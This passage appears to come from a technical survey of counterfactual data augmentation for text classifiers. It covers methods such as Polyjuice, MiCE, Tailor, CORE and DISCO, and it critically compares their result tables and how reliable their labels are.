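- The flip score is 1 if the model now predicts the intended label and 0 if it does not.
- The margin score is between 0 and 1. After a successful flip, it measures how far the new label is ahead of the old one in the model's raw output. After a failed one, it measures how much support the old label has lost.
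- The edit score is $1 - d/|x|$, where $d$ is the edit distance and $|x|$ the length of the original. It is negative if the edit distance is greater than the length of the original.

The flip and edit scores have a weight of 1, and the margin score has a weight between 0.5 and 2, depending on the model and dataset. With all weights at 1, three invented edits might score as follows.

| Edit | Flip | Margin | Edit score | Total |
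|---|---|---|---|---|
| changes 30% of the text and flips the prediction | 1 | 0.88 | 0.7 | 2.58 |
| rewrites everything and flips the prediction | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.98 |
| changes 10% of the text without a flip | 0 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 1.63 |

The highest-scoring edit becomes the preferred one, $w$, and the lowest-scoring one the rejected one, $l$. If the model has returned the original text unchanged, that copy becomes the rejected edit. The program drops a text if none of its ten edits flips the prediction, which happened for about 8% of them. The model then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization, whose loss is

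$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to an edit, $\pi_0$ is the probability it assigned before this training, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred edit becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. This method trains on a fixed collection of pairs, whereas RCDA keeps generating and scoring new sentences during training.

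Wang and colleagues used two datasets in the same seven languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili. SIB200 has sentences on topics such as health and travel, and TAXI1500 has Bible verses in categories such as "faith" and "violence". They made 600 preference pairs per language for SIB200 and 800 for TAXI1500, and trained four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each training run took about an hour at most on a single processor.

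After the training, the share of edits that changed the model's prediction was 12.55% higher in relative terms than with prompting alone, and the edits stayed slightly closer in meaning to the originals. For the largest model, Gemma3-12B, the share rose from 81% to 85% on SIB200 and from 75% to 79% on TAXI1500. This measure counts a change to any other label, but training data needs edits with the intended label. Models fine-tuned on only the preferred edits, without the rejected ones, produced edits that changed predictions almost as often but kept less of the original meaning.

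To test the edits as training data, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma3-12B on the original texts, either alone or with one edited version of each. They used only edits for which the model predicted the intended label. The table shows accuracy on unedited test texts, averaged over the seven languages.

| Training data | SIB200 | TAXI1500 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 87.8 | 49.0 |
| Originals | 92.5 | 76.9 |
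| Originals and edits from prompting alone | 91.8 | 75.2 |
| Originals and edits after fine-tuning on preferred edits | 93.0 | 76.6 |
| Originals and edits after preference training | 93.1 | 77.2 |

Edits from prompting alone lowered accuracy, so the preference training made them more useful, but the improvement over using no edits is tiny. The TAXI1500 scores for single languages move in steps of 0.9 points, which implies about 111 test verses per language. The 0.3-point gain on that dataset is therefore three more correct answers out of about 777. The test texts also come from the same collections as the training texts, and the researchers did not compare the edits with an equal number of additional original texts.

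### Prediction flips without label flips

A generator that learns from a classifier's output will produce whatever raises its score, and none of these scores measures the gold label directly. *LexicalAT* illustrates the problem because it uses nearly the same reward for the opposite purpose. Xu and colleagues reward an edit when it lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label, but they use WordNet synonyms and related words so that the label should stay the same. In their example, "one of the biggest disappointments of the year" becomes "one of the biggest boredom of the period", which the classifier wrongly labels positive and they treat as a negative training example. Early in RCDA's training, when $\alpha$ is 0, the same sentence would earn a high reward as a successful reversal and enter the training data as positive.

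RCDA's word lists offer some protection because they steer the generator toward antonyms. The reversed predictor offers much less, because it learns from the generator's own sentences and treats their reversed labels as correct. For example, the generator might replace "story" with "narration" in positive reviews and with "tale" in negative ones, without changing any opinion. The reversed predictor could then learn that "narration" means "negative" and "tale" means "positive", and these edits would earn full reward once $\alpha$ reached 1. There is no evidence that this happened, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Xin and colleagues report having people check the labels of the generated sentences.

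In MACRO, the same model writes the edits and classifies them. When Wang and colleagues removed the edit score for Qwen3-8B, the share of English SIB200 edits that changed the model's prediction rose from 74% to 93%, but their similarity in meaning to the originals fell from 0.66 to 0.35. The edit score prevents this kind of rewriting, but it can't detect a small edit that changes the prediction without changing the meaning. It may favor such edits, since a change that exploits a quirk of the model can be smaller than one that changes the meaning.

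When a classifier is usually wrong, a change in its prediction is weak evidence about the gold label. Before training, Gemma3-12B labeled 49.0% of the TAXI1500 test verses correctly, and Qwen3-8B only 28.9%. Preference training hardly changed Gemma3-12B's accuracy and slightly improved Qwen3-8B's, so it did not make their predictions change more often by making them worse classifiers.

One published edit changes a sentence about the early detection of cancer and other diseases, whose gold label is "health". Qwen3-8B labeled the original "science/technology". The edited version is about "early discovery of destinations, tuberculosis, HIV and malaria to tourists", apparently an attempt to make the topic travel, and the model labeled it "health". This counts as a success on the main measure, although the model only switched from a wrong label to the one that was correct for the original. Other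 edits do change the topic. One turned a sentence about running half a mile into one about a legislative agenda, replacing "endurance" with "compromise". Wang and colleagues did no human evaluation, citing its cost and the difficulty of finding speakers of some of the languages, so the proportion of edits that change the topic is unknown.

The problem remains when the classifier's feedback goes into a prompt instead of a training loss. *iFlip* (2026) gives a language model the label a classifier predicts for its edit, along with the classifier's confidence, and prompts it to move the text closer to the original while keeping that label. This pushes edits toward the classifier's decision boundary, where its predictions are least reliable.

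*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) treats the label of each generated text as unknown. A separate classifier takes the original and edited texts together and predicts whether the gold label has changed. An edited text whose label hasn't changed can then be added to the training data with its original label instead of a wrong new one.

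## Fine-tuned language models as editors, 2020 to 2023

From 2020, researchers taught pretrained language models to write edits that word lists can't produce, such as "is supposed to be fantastic". The usual method is to hide part of a text, put a note in front describing the hidden part, and fine-tune the model to restore it. The note might give the text's sentiment or the grammatical role of the missing words. Once the model has learned to rely on the note, changing the note changes what it writes. Given "negative" and "The film was ___ from start to finish", the model should fill the gap with a complaint, even if the original said "a delight".

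An edit from a fine-tuned model usually reads well, but its gold label still has to be worked out, which proved harder than writing the edit. For example, a model can change "It is great for kids" to "It is great for adults" or "It is great for no one". Both are good English, but only the second makes the review negative.

### Polyjuice

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to edit sentences for any task. The user supplies a sentence and, optionally, a control code that names the type of edit and a template that shows where to make changes. For "It is great for kids", the code "negation" and the template "It is ___ great for ___", the model can fill the gaps with "not" and "children". If the user leaves out the code or the template, the model generates it.

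The table shows what each code does to "A dog is embraced by the woman", and how many training pairs had that code.

| Code | Edit | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "is not embraced" | 9,549 |
| Quantifier | "Three dogs are embraced" | 3,462 |
| Lexical | "embraced" becomes "attacked" | 44,750 |
| Resemantic | "embraced by the woman" becomes "wrapped in a blanket" | 30,821 |
| Insert | "the little woman" | 20,667 |
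| Delete | removes a short phrase | 20,167 |
| Restructure | "embraced by" becomes "hugging" | 11,129 |
| Shuffle | "dog" and "woman" change places | 13,377 |

Another 32,529 pairs differed too broadly for any of these codes, bringing the total to 186,451. Wu and colleagues took most of the pairs from existing collections of paraphrases, sentences with swapped words and similar material. A program compared the two sentences in each pair and assigned the code for the change that affected the meaning most. The researchers then blanked out different amounts of each sentence, from the changed words alone to the whole sentence, which gave 657,144 training prompts. Training took about eight hours on two graphics processors.

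Only about 14% of the pairs came from the 2019 film reviews and the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, in which people had edited texts to change their labels. The model was therefore trained on few edits that reverse a label, and its prompt has no place to specify a label. When people labeled its output for three tasks, 40% to 63% of the edits kept the original label.

The edits did well on other measures. They changed about a quarter of the words in a sentence. RoBERTa, filling in single words, changed only 14%, but its edits were less varied. After a filter removed edits to which GPT-2 assigned a much lower probability than the original, crowd workers judged 86% of the remaining edits to SNLI sentences likely to have been written by a native speaker, as well as 78% of those to film review sentences and 76% of those to Quora questions.

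The codes helped more with some edits than with others. When asked for a negation, the model produced at least one in a set of three outputs 47% of the time, compared with 5% for a version trained without codes. For quantifiers, the code raised the success rate only from 50% to 56%. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) later tried Polyjuice on sentences that mention sensitive attributes. Some outputs still contained the marker for a blank and had to be cleaned up.

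### MiCE

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) explain a classifier's decisions by looking for the smallest edit that changes its prediction. Unlike Polyjuice, MiCE edits toward a chosen label and needs no pairs of original and edited texts. They trained its editor on the same ordinary texts as the classifier.

The program first measures how strongly the classifier depends on each word. If $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents word $i$ and $z_y$ is the classifier's raw score for label $y$, the word's importance is

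$$g_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_1$$

which is large when a slight change to the word would change the score a lot. The program masks between 20% and 55% of the words, starting with the most important, and puts the label in front. It then trains T5 to restore the masked words. T5 learns in this way which words go with which label.

To edit a positive review, the program writes "negative" in front, masks the most important words again, and has T5 fill the gaps in 15 ways. It uses binary search to choose how much to mask, so it masks less after a success and more after a failure. If no candidate changes the prediction, it keeps the three that came closest and edits them again, for up to three rounds. A later round can require 180 candidates, because the program tries four masking levels on each of the three texts and fills the gaps in 15 ways at each level.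 One film review takes about 15 seconds.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on RoBERTa-large classifiers for three tasks. They measured fluency by dividing a language model's loss on the edited text by its loss on the original, so a ratio of 1 means the edit is as natural as the original.

| Texts | Training of the editor | Predictions flipped | Words changed | Fluency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
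| Film reviews | important words masked | 100% | 17.3% | 0.98 |
| | random words masked | 100% | 25.7% | 0.96 |
| | none | 99.5% | 36.0% | 0.96 |
| Newsgroup posts | important words masked | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.97 |
| | random words masked | 96.8% | 37.8% | 0.93 |
| | none | 94.1% | 41.8% | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | important words masked | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.98 |
| | random words masked | 79.9% | 44.0% | 0.95 |

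Even an untrained editor changed nearly every prediction on film reviews, because a search through enough candidate edits will usually find one that flips the prediction. Training the editor mainly made the edits smaller.

On 76 reviews that experts had also edited, MiCE changed 17.9% of the words and the experts changed 14.9%. MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the experts changed. This doesn't prove that MiCE's edits are wrong, since there are several ways to reverse a review. But one of its published examples is clearly wrong as training data. A reviewer praises the "outstanding acting abilities" in a war film and gives it 7/10. MiCE changes the rating to 4/10 and leaves the praise. The classifier then predicts "negative", though most people would still call the review positive.

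MiCE's edits can help people find faults in the classifier. In the 902 smallest edits, numerical ratings were among the items MiCE changed most often relative to how common they are, which suggests that when a review contains a score, the classifier may ignore the rest. However, Ross and colleagues warn that naively adding such edits to the training data could make models more biased.

### Tailor

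*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lets users control the meaning of each phrase. It describes a sentence by its semantic roles, which record who did what to whom, where and when. In "In the operation room, the doctor comforted the athlete", the doctor is the agent, the athlete is the patient, and the opening phrase is the location. The note in front of the text lists the roles to fill and the tense and voice of the verb. In the note, a user can also require exact words, require only a keyword, or leave the wording open.

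Exchanging the agent and the patient gives "the athlete comforted the doctor". Users can also combine changes. If they replace the location with a time, put the verb in the present tense and loosen the wording of the patient, the model generates "In the midst of the earthquake, the doctor is comforting the athlete panicking."

The training data came from OntoNotes, a collection of text in which people had marked semantic roles. The researchers masked phrases and fine-tuned T5 to restore them from the codes. A model trained only this way may ignore the codes when the context suggests something more usual. If the text mentions an operating room, for example, the model might make the doctor do the comforting regardless of the codes. So they added examples whose codes conflict with the sentence and trained the model to give those sentences a low probability, a method called unlikelihood training.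 They used 223,000 matching examples and 541,000 conflicting ones.

Tailor's fluency ratio was 0.98. The conflicting examples raised the share of phrases with the requested role from 60.3% to 70.5%, and the share with the requested wording from 45.1% to 64.5%. These figures come from a separate program that makes mistakes of its own. To measure closeness, the researchers compared the phrases that changed with those that should have, which gave an F1 score of 64.3. This score isn't comparable to MiCE's share of changed words, because it counts missing changes as errors as well as unnecessary ones.

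The codes don't include a label, so the user has to know which change of meaning will affect the label. The researchers wrote rules that imitate existing contrast sets, and two of the researchers inspected the results for 100 originals per task. They counted an original as a success if an edit changed the correct answer and needed at most minor repairs. The success rate was 82% for BoolQ questions, 71% for sentences about the order of events, and 65% for parsing, even though the inspectors could choose among ten edits of each sentence for parsing.

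A rule can also supply the labels without human inspection, though somewhat less accurately. For NLI, the researchers used an existing hypothesis as the new premise and swapped its agent and patient to make the new hypothesis. "The doctor comforted the athlete" doesn't entail "The athlete comforted the doctor", so they treated such pairs as non-entailments. Adding 10,987 of these pairs, equal to 2% of SNLI's training set, raised RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS from 64.7% to 70.5% and left its SNLI accuracy at 91.1%.

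Two large changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the overall HANS score. Accuracy on pairs without entailment rose from 30.5% to 59.7%, while accuracy on pairs with entailment fell from 99.0% to 81.3%. Part of the gain may simply come from predicting "entailment" less often. The rule also mislabels some sentences. For example, "Anna married Tom" does entail "Tom married Anna".

### Variations on the recipe

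Other systems changed parts of this procedure. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (2020), known as GYC, steers GPT-2 without fine-tuning it, using a separate model that the user plugs in, such as one that recognizes sentiment or names. *AutoCAD* (2022) finds the words that matter to a classifier and regenerates them toward a target label, as MiCE does, but its purpose is to make training data. It also borrows the idea of unlikelihood training. FlipDA, which Zhou, Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2021 for tasks with very few labeled examples, uses T5 to generate many candidates for the opposite label and a classifier to select the most convincing.

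Two later papers criticize Polyjuice. *TIGTEC* (2023) objects that Polyjuice needs human-made counterfactuals for training, which don't exist for every task. This is only partly right, because Wu and colleagues used Polyjuice on Quora questions without any Quora pairs in its training data. *AutoCAD* makes the stronger objection that Polyjuice doesn't target a particular label, so people still have to label its output.

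### Finding the answer first

In question answering, the correct answer can be known before the edit is written. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) describes RGF ("retrieve, generate, filter"). The method starts with a question such as "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club", whose answer is Trent Cotchin. It then uses REALM, a model that searches Wikipedia and extracts answers, to find other passages that seem to answer the question. One names Jeff Hogg and another Steve Morris.

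Neither Hogg nor Morris is the correct answer to the original question, so a language model writes a new question for each. For Hogg it is "Who captained the team in 1994", and for Morris it is "Who captained the reserve team in the VFL league". A final step filters the results. A model trained on these pairs learns to use the year or the team, without anyone having to list these as things to vary. The method depends on REALM's mistakes, since a search that returned only the correct answer would provide nothing to contrast.

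The question can still fail to match its answer, but that is easier to check than an unknown label. The new example is less similar to the original, however, because both the question and the passage change.

Later work kept the idea but replaced the fine-tuned generator with a prompted model. *CATfOOD* (2023) retrieves a passage in the same way, then shows a large language model the original question and answer as an example and has it write a new pair. More than 90% of the questions were fluent. *COFFEQA* (2026) also chooses the new answer first but leaves the question unchanged. GPT-4o-mini proposes another answer of the same type, such as a different person or date, and edits the passage to support it. This keeps the two versions much more similar, but the edited passage will usually be false, whereas RGF's passages come from Wikipedia.

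### What human labeling costs

For classification tasks, the simplest solution is to have people label the edits a model generates. Wu and colleagues showed crowd workers an original text, its label, and three Polyjuice edits, and asked them to label each edit or reject it as unnatural. Two workers labeled each edit, and the researchers kept an edit only if both workers gave it the same label. One of the researchers labeled 100 edits and agreed with the workers on 88% of them.

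Workers took a median of 10 seconds to label each edit, or about 36 seconds counting rejected edits and unreliable workers. Wu and colleagues compare this with about two minutes to write an NLI edit by hand in 2019, which gives the saving of around 70% in their abstract. But many of the labeled edits did not change the label. If only 37% to 60% did, each label-changing edit took 60 to 97 seconds, and the saving falls to between 19% and 50%. On the other hand, the two minutes don't include the checking that the 2019 edits also needed.

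Edits that keep the original label have some value, and the researchers trained on them as well as on edits that change it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20,000 SNLI pairs plus 1,574 examples from one of three sources. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | More SNLI pairs | Human edits | Polyjuice edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| MNLI | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Edited pairs from 2019 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
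| Single-word changes | 86.4 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| Function words | 54.5 | 55.8 | 57.7 |
| Mixed diagnostic test | 56.0 | 56.4 | 57.5 |

The Polyjuice edits were about as useful as human ones, and more useful on the last two tests. Neither kind helped much on MNLI, in line with what Huang and colleagues had found. In a pilot, Polyjuice edits in random places were no better than extra SNLI pairs, so the researchers placed the blanks on chosen words such as prepositions. For example, "His surfboard is beneath him" became "His surfboard is next to him".

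For sentiment, replacing 2,000 extra original examples with Polyjuice edits raised accuracy by 1.6 to 1.8 points on two sets of tweets but by almost nothing on Yelp. Using as many edits as originals could lower accuracy.

The labeled edits also worked as contrast sets. A sentiment classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.9% on the edits, and it classified both versions correctly in 76.1% of cases. All three figures are close to those for the experts' film review edits, though the classifier and dataset differ. Non-experts who label edits can evidently produce a similarly difficult test in much less time.

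### Predicting the labels

Human labeling still limits how many edits anyone can use. A sentiment classifier trained only on the originals could label the edits instead, but the labels would include its mistakes, such as marking "This movie was supposed to be amazing" as positive.

In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues use a pairwise classifier to label an edited text by comparing it with the original. The pairwise classifier also receives the original's gold label and the sentiment classifier's predictions for both texts. For example, given the original "This movie is full of grace", labeled positive, it must predict that replacing "grace" with "mistakes" reverses the label and replacing it with "finesse" does not. This should take less data than learning sentiment from scratch, because the original's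 label is given and the classifier only has to learn the effect of the edit.

The pairwise classifier needs some human labels to learn from, and the researchers choose the edits that should teach it most. They run it several times on each edit with random parts of the network switched off. In its standard form, the score for an edit $x'$ is

$$H\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y' \mid x')\right] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\!\left[p_t(y' \mid x')\right]$$

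where $p_t$ is the prediction in run $t$, $T$ is the number of runs and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty. Suppose that two runs give a "positive" label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each run alone has an entropy of 0.47, so the score is 0.53. If both runs give 0.5, the score is 0. The method therefore favors edits on which the runs confidently disagree over edits that every run finds ambiguous. The researchers also fine-tune Polyjuice to generate more edits with high scores.

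They tested this with 1,000 Polyjuice edits of film review sentences, 100 of which people had labeled. The table shows the sentiment classifier's error rate in percent after training with different labels for the other 900. The column for new edits averages the error rates for the eight perturbation types.

| Edits added to the training data | New edits | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
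| None | 19.2 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| 100 with human labels | 5.0 | | | | |
| Those and 900 with the original's label | 7.3 | 11.3 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 15.4 |
| Those and 900 labeled by the sentiment classifier | 6.9 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
| Those and 900 labeled by the pairwise classifier | 1.9 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

(For edits with the original's label, the researchers reversed the label if the edit was a negation.)

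A hundred human labels were enough to remove most of the errors on new edits. Adding 900 edits with poor labels made the classifier worse, but adding them with labels from the pairwise classifier helped considerably. Balashankar and colleagues report that the result on new edits was comparable to having people label all 1,000.

Training with edits reduced errors on the four outside datasets in the table by 22% to 36% compared with training without them. The abstract gives 14% to 21%, which doesn't match the results in the paper. Active selection accounts for much of the improvement on Amazon product reviews, where the error rate was 12.9% with it and 17.2% without it. It made no difference on IMDb.

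The pairwise classifier also worked on types of edit it had not been trained on. When the researchers removed one type from the pairwise classifier's training data, the sentiment classifier's error on that type stayed below 2.6%. When they also removed it from the sentiment classifier's training data, the error rose to between 5% and 13%, which supports Joshi and He's argument for varied edits.

These results are impressive for 100 labels, but the researchers did not examine the quality of the edits or their labels. In one of their sample pairs, adding "not" to "A dog is embraced by the dog" changes the label from positive to negative, though neither sentence is about a film. The new edits in the test also came from Polyjuice, so success on them partly reflects familiarity with Polyjuice's style.

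### Looser rewrites

Howard and colleagues questioned whether the edits needed to be minimal. Small changes often leave part of the old opinion in place, and a model with more freedom to edit might reach the new label more often. Their method, NeuroCounterfactuals, keeps what a sentence is about and rewrites the rest.

A program first picks out the concepts in the sentence by matching its phrases to ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. These are mostly nouns, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and rarely express an opinion. A version of GPT-2 that the researchers fine-tuned only on sentences with the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence, and a search procedure makes it include the concepts:

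$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\ p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{j} (1 - C_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the new sentence $y$ given the opening words $x$, and $C_j$ is 1 if concept $j$ appears in the sentence and 0 otherwise. A large $\lambda$ heavily penalizes leaving out a concept. In the looser version of the method, $x$ is only the first word of the original, while in the tighter version it is the longest opening that a sentiment classifier labels neutral.

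This solved one of the cases that word swapping could not, the Dreamcast review that ends "I can't wait to buy it for PS2". The tighter version changes the ending to "i can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox". It cannot edit "Long, boring, blasphemous", because that text has no neutral opening to keep before the opinion begins.

The rewrites were more fluent than human edits, as measured by perplexity (12.7 for the tighter version, against 19.3), but much further from the originals. Their average edit distance was 48 for the tighter version and 89 for the looser one, compared with 20 for human edits. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences from film reviews, with or without edits, and measured its accuracy in percent.

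| Test | No edits | Looser rewrites | Tighter rewrites | Human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 93.2 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Revised film reviews | 92.1 | 93.4 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| Expert contrast set | 86.9 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| SST-2 | 90.3 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 |
| Twitter | 77.9 | 78.0 | 78.8 | 81.3 |
| Yelp | 94.7 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.9 |
| Amazon | 90.4 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 92.0 |

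Both versions beat human edits on SST-2, Yelp and Amazon, even though the human set was larger. Human edits were clearly better on tweets and edited reviews. With 2,203 edits from each source, the results on Amazon were tied, and the lead on Yelp shrank to at most 0.4 points, less than the variation between training runs.

On SST-2, the rewrites still led by about a point. But Howard and colleagues generated them with GPT-2 models trained on all of SST-2, including its test sentences. They consider it unlikely that the classifier's training data contained SST-2 text, since the originals came from IMDb. The rewrites could still have reflected some of SST-2's style and vocabulary, so this lead is weaker evidence than one on an unrelated dataset would be.

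Surprisingly, the rewrites helped even though only 40% of the looser ones and 46% of the tighter ones had passed the researchers' check for sense and sentiment. Some of the failures were merely incoherent, which probably does less harm than a wrong label. Not all of the benefit came from adding sentences of the opposite sentiment, because accuracy fell on every test except the original film reviews when the researchers stopped requiring rewrites to include the original's concepts.

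## Prompting large language models and filtering their edits, from 2022

Polyjuice offered eight kinds of edit, and adding a ninth would have meant retraining it. GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, can pick up a task from a few examples in its input, a technique called few-shot prompting. The user writes an instruction, adds two to four texts with their edited versions, and ends with a new text. The model then writes the edited version of the new text. Its weights stay the same, so a new task or kind of edit requires only a new prompt.

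With prompting alone, GPT-3 tends to make the same few easy edits, such as inserting "not", and many of its edits don't give the text the intended label. In 2022, one group of researchers worked on the lack of variety and another on the wrong labels.

### Retrieving words from real text

Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, used real text to make the model's edits more varied. Their program searches a large collection of text for passages with the opposite label, then gives GPT-3 words from those passages to use in its edits.

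An ordinary search program would be of little use here because the closest match to a negative review is another negative review. The researchers therefore trained their own retriever from two BERT networks. One turns the text to be edited into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each passage in the collection. They used a contrastive loss, as PairCFR later did, to make a text's list more similar to that of its counterfactual version than to those of a paraphrase and of the text itself. The retriever thus learns to select texts that resemble the original in everything except the label. For film reviews, the training pairs were the human edits of 2019, so the method still depends on some human editing. For NLI, the pairs were hypotheses that annotators had written for the same premise with opposite labels. The researchers left out neutral examples because these made the search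 results too noisy.

The collection for film reviews holds about 8 million sentences from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb. For an input describing a sequel as "opaque, self-indulgent and just plain boring", the retriever finds "The most delightful trailer ever". That sentence has the right sentiment but is about something else, so it can't serve as the edit. The program removes words such as "the" and "and" from it and passes the remaining words to GPT-3 as a list.

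The prompt repeats the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their crowd workers and adds a request to use a few words from the list. It then gives two worked examples for reviews or four for NLI. In one NLI example, the original hypothesis, "Regional efforts have not stopped", follows from a premise about efforts that are underway. The word list includes "hold", "put" and "on", and the edited hypothesis is "Regional efforts are on hold at the moment."

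The retrieved words change what GPT-3 writes. In one example, the premise gives a tax bill of "a hundred and thirty five" and the hypothesis is "My taxes are $135." Without retrieved words, GPT-3 changed the hypothesis to "My taxes are not $135." With words from a sentence about a sister who spent "over $2,000" on a computer she will "probably" never use, it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135." This avoids the usual negation, although "probably" makes the label debatable. Across the NLI data, negations made up about 15% of edits without retrieved words and 7% of edits with them.

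Dixit and colleagues edited 1,700 film reviews and added them to the full IMDb training set. They then trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Added to the training data | Original reviews | Expert contrast set | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.0 | 81.4 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
| Amazon film reviews | 91.2 | 82.2 | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 |
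| Human edits | 91.3 | 86.7 | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieved words | 91.1 | 83.4 | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| Retrieved text without editing | 91.5 | 79.3 | 74.1 | 88.3 | 91.2 |
| GPT-3 edits with retrieved words | 91.2 | 84.6 | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 |

Adding retrieval to GPT-3 improved results by more than two points on Twitter and SST-2 but gave no improvement on Yelp. Human edits still gave better results on the contrast set, which itself consists of human edits.

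In NLI, the choice of retriever had a large effect on HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut. DeBERTa scored 68.2% after training on MNLI alone. Adding about 9,500 edits made with words from the trained retriever raised this to 72.6%. Edits that GPT-3 wrote unaided lowered it to 64.4%, and edits made with words from a simple keyword search lowered it to 60.5%. Differences on most of the other tests were under two points.

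These gains are surprising because Dixit and colleagues didn't filter the edits. When they checked a sample of 100 by hand, 41% of the film review edits and 40% of the NLI edits had the wrong label. The wrong labels probably did little harm because there were few edits, with about 700 wrong labels among more than 25,000 reviews, or under 3%. The edits also changed around half of the text, compared with 16% for human edits, so some of the benefit may come from new wording. The same may be true of Howard and colleagues' looser rewrites.

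The researchers also tested whether the retriever could help human editors. People who saw retrieved sentences made more varied edits to 200 MNLI examples than people who did not. However, crowd workers did poorly with the retrieved sentences, so graduate students in computer science replaced them for that half of the experiment. The difference may therefore reflect who did the editing.

### A teacher model as filter

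Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, expected many of GPT-3's edits to fail, so they had it write far more than they needed and kept those that a separate NLI classifier, the teacher, confirmed. They then trained a smaller student model on those edits.

The method edits only the premise. A parser splits it into phrases, and a program replaces one phrase with a blank. The program then prompts a language model to fill the blank, giving it the hypothesis and specifying whether the hypothesis should be true, false or merely possible. Suppose the premise is "A man in a red shirt is sleeping on a bench" and the hypothesis is "A man is awake." Replacing "is sleeping" can make the hypothesis true, but replacing "on a bench" probably can't. The program doesn't identify the useful phrases beforehand, so it sends a separate request for every phrase.

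GPT-3 normally continues a text from left to right, so it often completed the sentence in a way that didn't fit the words after the blank. Chen and colleagues therefore also used its insertion mode, which uses the text on both sides of the blank. This mode needs no worked examples, so each request is shorter and cheaper.

Filtering has two stages. Simple rules first remove outputs that copy the prompt or repeat the premise or hypothesis. They also remove edits that rely on a negation word or make the two sentences overlap too much, which are the habits that had introduced biases into the 2019 data. The teacher then compares the edited premise $P'$ with the original $P$:

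$$\Delta = p(l' \mid P', H) - p(l' \mid P, H)$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis, $l'$ the intended label and $p$ the probability that the teacher assigns to that label. If the probability of "entailment" rises from 0.05 to 0.92, $\Delta$ is 0.87 and the edit is a good candidate. The teacher was a DeBERTa model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on SNLI and three other collections.

The final dataset has 75,000 examples. It seems to include originals as well as edits, since 9,582 of its examples were duplicates when the researchers merged it with 100,000 ordinary SNLI pairs. The paper doesn't state what share of GPT-3's outputs passed the filter.

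Without seeing the originals, three crowd workers labeled each of 510 random examples that had passed the teacher model's filter. By majority vote, 83% had the intended label, about the same share as for the human edits from 2019 in the same test. GPT-3 was weak at producing contradictions. When it was prompted to turn an entailment into a contradiction, 79% of the results were contradictions and 19% were neutral. A new phrase often adds a detail that leaves the hypothesis undecided instead of ruling it out.

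The student was RoBERTa-large. All scores in the table are percentages. MNLI-hard contains MNLI examples that are difficult to solve from the hypothesis alone, and QNLI is a dataset adapted from question answering. The last column shows how often the student got both versions right in pairs that GPT-3 wrote and people labeled.

| Training data | Examples | HANS | Stress test | MNLI-hard | QNLI | Both versions right |
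|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 73.1 | 72.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 | |
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 51.1 |
| Part of SNLI and Tailor edits | 192,457 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 64.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 |
| Part of SNLI and human edits | 108,330 | 65.5 | 71.3 | 79.0 | 72.8 | 54.1 |
| Part of SNLI and DISCO | 165,418 | 70.1 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 | 60.3 |
| DISCO only | 75,000 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 63.1 |

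Adding DISCO to the smaller SNLI set improved the score in every column. More data can't be the whole explanation, because the full SNLI set is over three times larger than the combined set and gave lower scores on three of the four tests where the two can be compared. The paper reports an average gain of 6.5 points on its seven robustness tests, but the seven scores in its main table average 74.8 without DISCO and 79.9 with it, a gain of 5.1.

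DISCO's advantage over human edits comes partly from scale, since the human set added only 8,330 examples. On the human-edited pairs from 2019, the student model did about equally well with either: it got both versions right 64.1% of the time with DISCO and 63.6% with the human edits.

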